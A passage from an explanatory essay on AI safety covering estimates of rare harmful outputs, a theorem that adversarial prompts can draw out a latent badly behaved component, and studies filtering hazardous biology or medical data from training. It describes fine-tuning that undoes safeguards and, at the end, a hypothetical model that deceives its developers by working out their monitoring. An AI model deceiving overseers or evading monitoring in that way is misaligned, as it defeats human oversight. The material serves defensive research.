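| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

In this case, a test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would very likely find no harmful behaviour. But the numbers imply that a million queries would include one that produces it in about one of every 15 replies.

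Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. Across all settings, however, the average error was a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

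The experiments extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, and a large deployment would need more. The method also assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That is a strong assumption. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the chance of extreme resource use in 12 models and found that it varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. The assumption fails entirely when someone adapts their prompts to the model's replies.

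### Weakened but not removed

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about prompts that someone chooses in order to bring out bad behaviour. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

The theorem treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊, where α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. It shows that if α is above zero, however small, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋.

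In Bayesian terms, a prompt is evidence about which component is generating the text, and each sentence can multiply the odds in favour of P₋ by some factor. The prompt length that guarantees success therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Reducing α from one in a million to one in a billion increases the main term by half. Drawing n responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds log n to the same sum, so best-of-1,000 lengthens the required prompt by exactly as much as making the bad component 1,000 times rarer.

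Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the split itself assumes almost nothing. The theorem depends mainly on two further assumptions. P₋ must produce bad behaviour on average after every possible prompt, and text from P₋ must remain distinguishable from text from P₊ by at least a fixed amount per sentence, however long the text gets.

These assumptions require more than a positive probability. The softmax gives every harmful text some probability, but much of that may be the nearly uniform smoothing that Hewitt and colleagues describe. Smoothing isn't a persistent source of bad behaviour that a prompt could amplify. Wolf and colleagues state in their abstract that the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, but this is true only within their framework.

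The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists, not that anyone can find it or that it would get past a filter on the model's inputs. It covers the next sentence, not a long piece of work, and it assumes that every sentence has a true score for good or bad behaviour. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the experiments used stand-ins. In those experiments, Llama 2 13B chat lost its good behaviour on a measure of agreeableness within a few sentences, about as fast as the theory predicted. Based on a further comparison, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would partly cancel the benefit.

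The theorem is a good reason not to treat a small α as protection against a determined user. But a prompt that gets a model to comply doesn't make it competent. If the model never learned the relevant facts, the bad component will get them wrong too.

### Filtering the training data

Pretraining tends to give a model good coverage of its data, so reweighting or conditioning can probably still produce any harmful text in that data. The alternative to relying on low probability is to remove the text before training.

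In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such topics. A simple program then searched the training data and let through any document with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total. In the full version of the pipeline, a small classifier reads the remaining 8% and decides which to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

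They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of general text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and specialised text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For a strongly filtered model, they removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the later text. For a more weakly filtered model, they used the classifier on the later text, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens.

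The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so in their first version O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the list of options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. The filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered one on the first version and no better than chance on the second. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not decline overall.

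The more impressive result is how long the filtered models stayed ignorant under further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing biology knowledge.

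That much further training takes only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the data would be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well. Putting a finished proof in the prompt has the same effect, which matters more as models gain search tools. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. But no combination withstood both further training and information in the prompt.

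All these models were small by current standards, had no instruction tuning and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. The results show that filtering can keep a body of facts out of a model, but they don't show what a much more capable model could work out from the biology left in its training data.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is wasteful when only a few sentences are harmful, and it misses harmful sentences in otherwise ordinary documents. The missed sentences can be enough for a model to learn from. GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from phrases quoted in its almost entirely English training data.

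In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read those tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaced them.

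They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering documents. Both factors grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. Token removal was also harder to reverse than unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method.

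Filtering slightly lowered biology scores but not scores in other subjects. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it removes more useful text and makes the model worse at everything. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might stop working in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

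After token removal, the model could still be trained to refuse medical questions, even though a model that knows no medicine might be expected to recognise them poorly. It refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. Document filtering did badly, because the model then refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026, *DETER*) also use the removed documents as negative examples. Every 50 training steps, they take one step to lower the model's probability of medical text. They then measure how many tokens of medical papers a model with about a billion parameters needs before it matches an unfiltered one. It needed 100,000 tokens after document filtering, 230,000 after token filtering and 2.09 million after their method.

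These figures look much worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi test how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and a model can probably learn their style and vocabulary long before it learns many facts. O'Brien and colleagues test whether it can answer expert questions. Still, the difference is a reason not to quote a single number for how long filtering lasts. Even the strongest method in *DETER* failed after training on text equal to 0.01% of the pretraining data.

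### Knowledge and dispositions

The filtering results are about knowledge, but much of the worry about AI concerns dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text (Maini et al., 2025; Li et al., 2025). After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from the first study and found that filtering didn't consistently help them resist harmful fine-tuning either.

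They speculate that the difference lies in what the model has to learn. A scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Toxicity and willingness to go along with harmful requests require no precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. The studies also differ in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly judges that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

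A rough calculation supports the distinction. Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on 20 facts, and a filtered model guesses each one correctly a quarter of the time. It gets all 20 right about once in a trillion attempts. Suppose also that the model attempts the procedure one time in 1,000. Making it try every time takes only 6.9 nats of KL divergence, which modest optimisation or a suitable prompt could achieve. It would still almost always fail. Someone who could check each fact separately would need only about 80 guesses, but would usually have much of the knowledge already.

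Deception, like the willingness to cause harm, is harder to filter out of training data than specific dangerous facts. To tell a useful lie, a model needs to know what is true, what the listener believes and what the listener would do if they believed something else. Novels, histories, court reports and advice on negotiation all teach this. Removing every description of a lie would be hopeless, and it would also make the model worse at noticing when someone is lying to it. Even without those descriptions, a model that can state a fact can state its opposite, and doing so may add very little to the KL divergence.

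No experiment here tests this directly, because none filtered for deception. Rathi and Radford are more hopeful and expect their results to extend to misalignment. They suggest removing stories in which AIs turn against people, as well as text about how developers test and monitor their models.

The second suggestion is more promising because it limits what the model knows. A model that wants to deceive its developers but has never read about their monitoring has to work out for itself what they can see. A capable model might manage that, or find a description with a search tool, in which case the filter would only have delayed it. Removing the stories might make a hostile persona less common, but the model could still assemble one from human villains.
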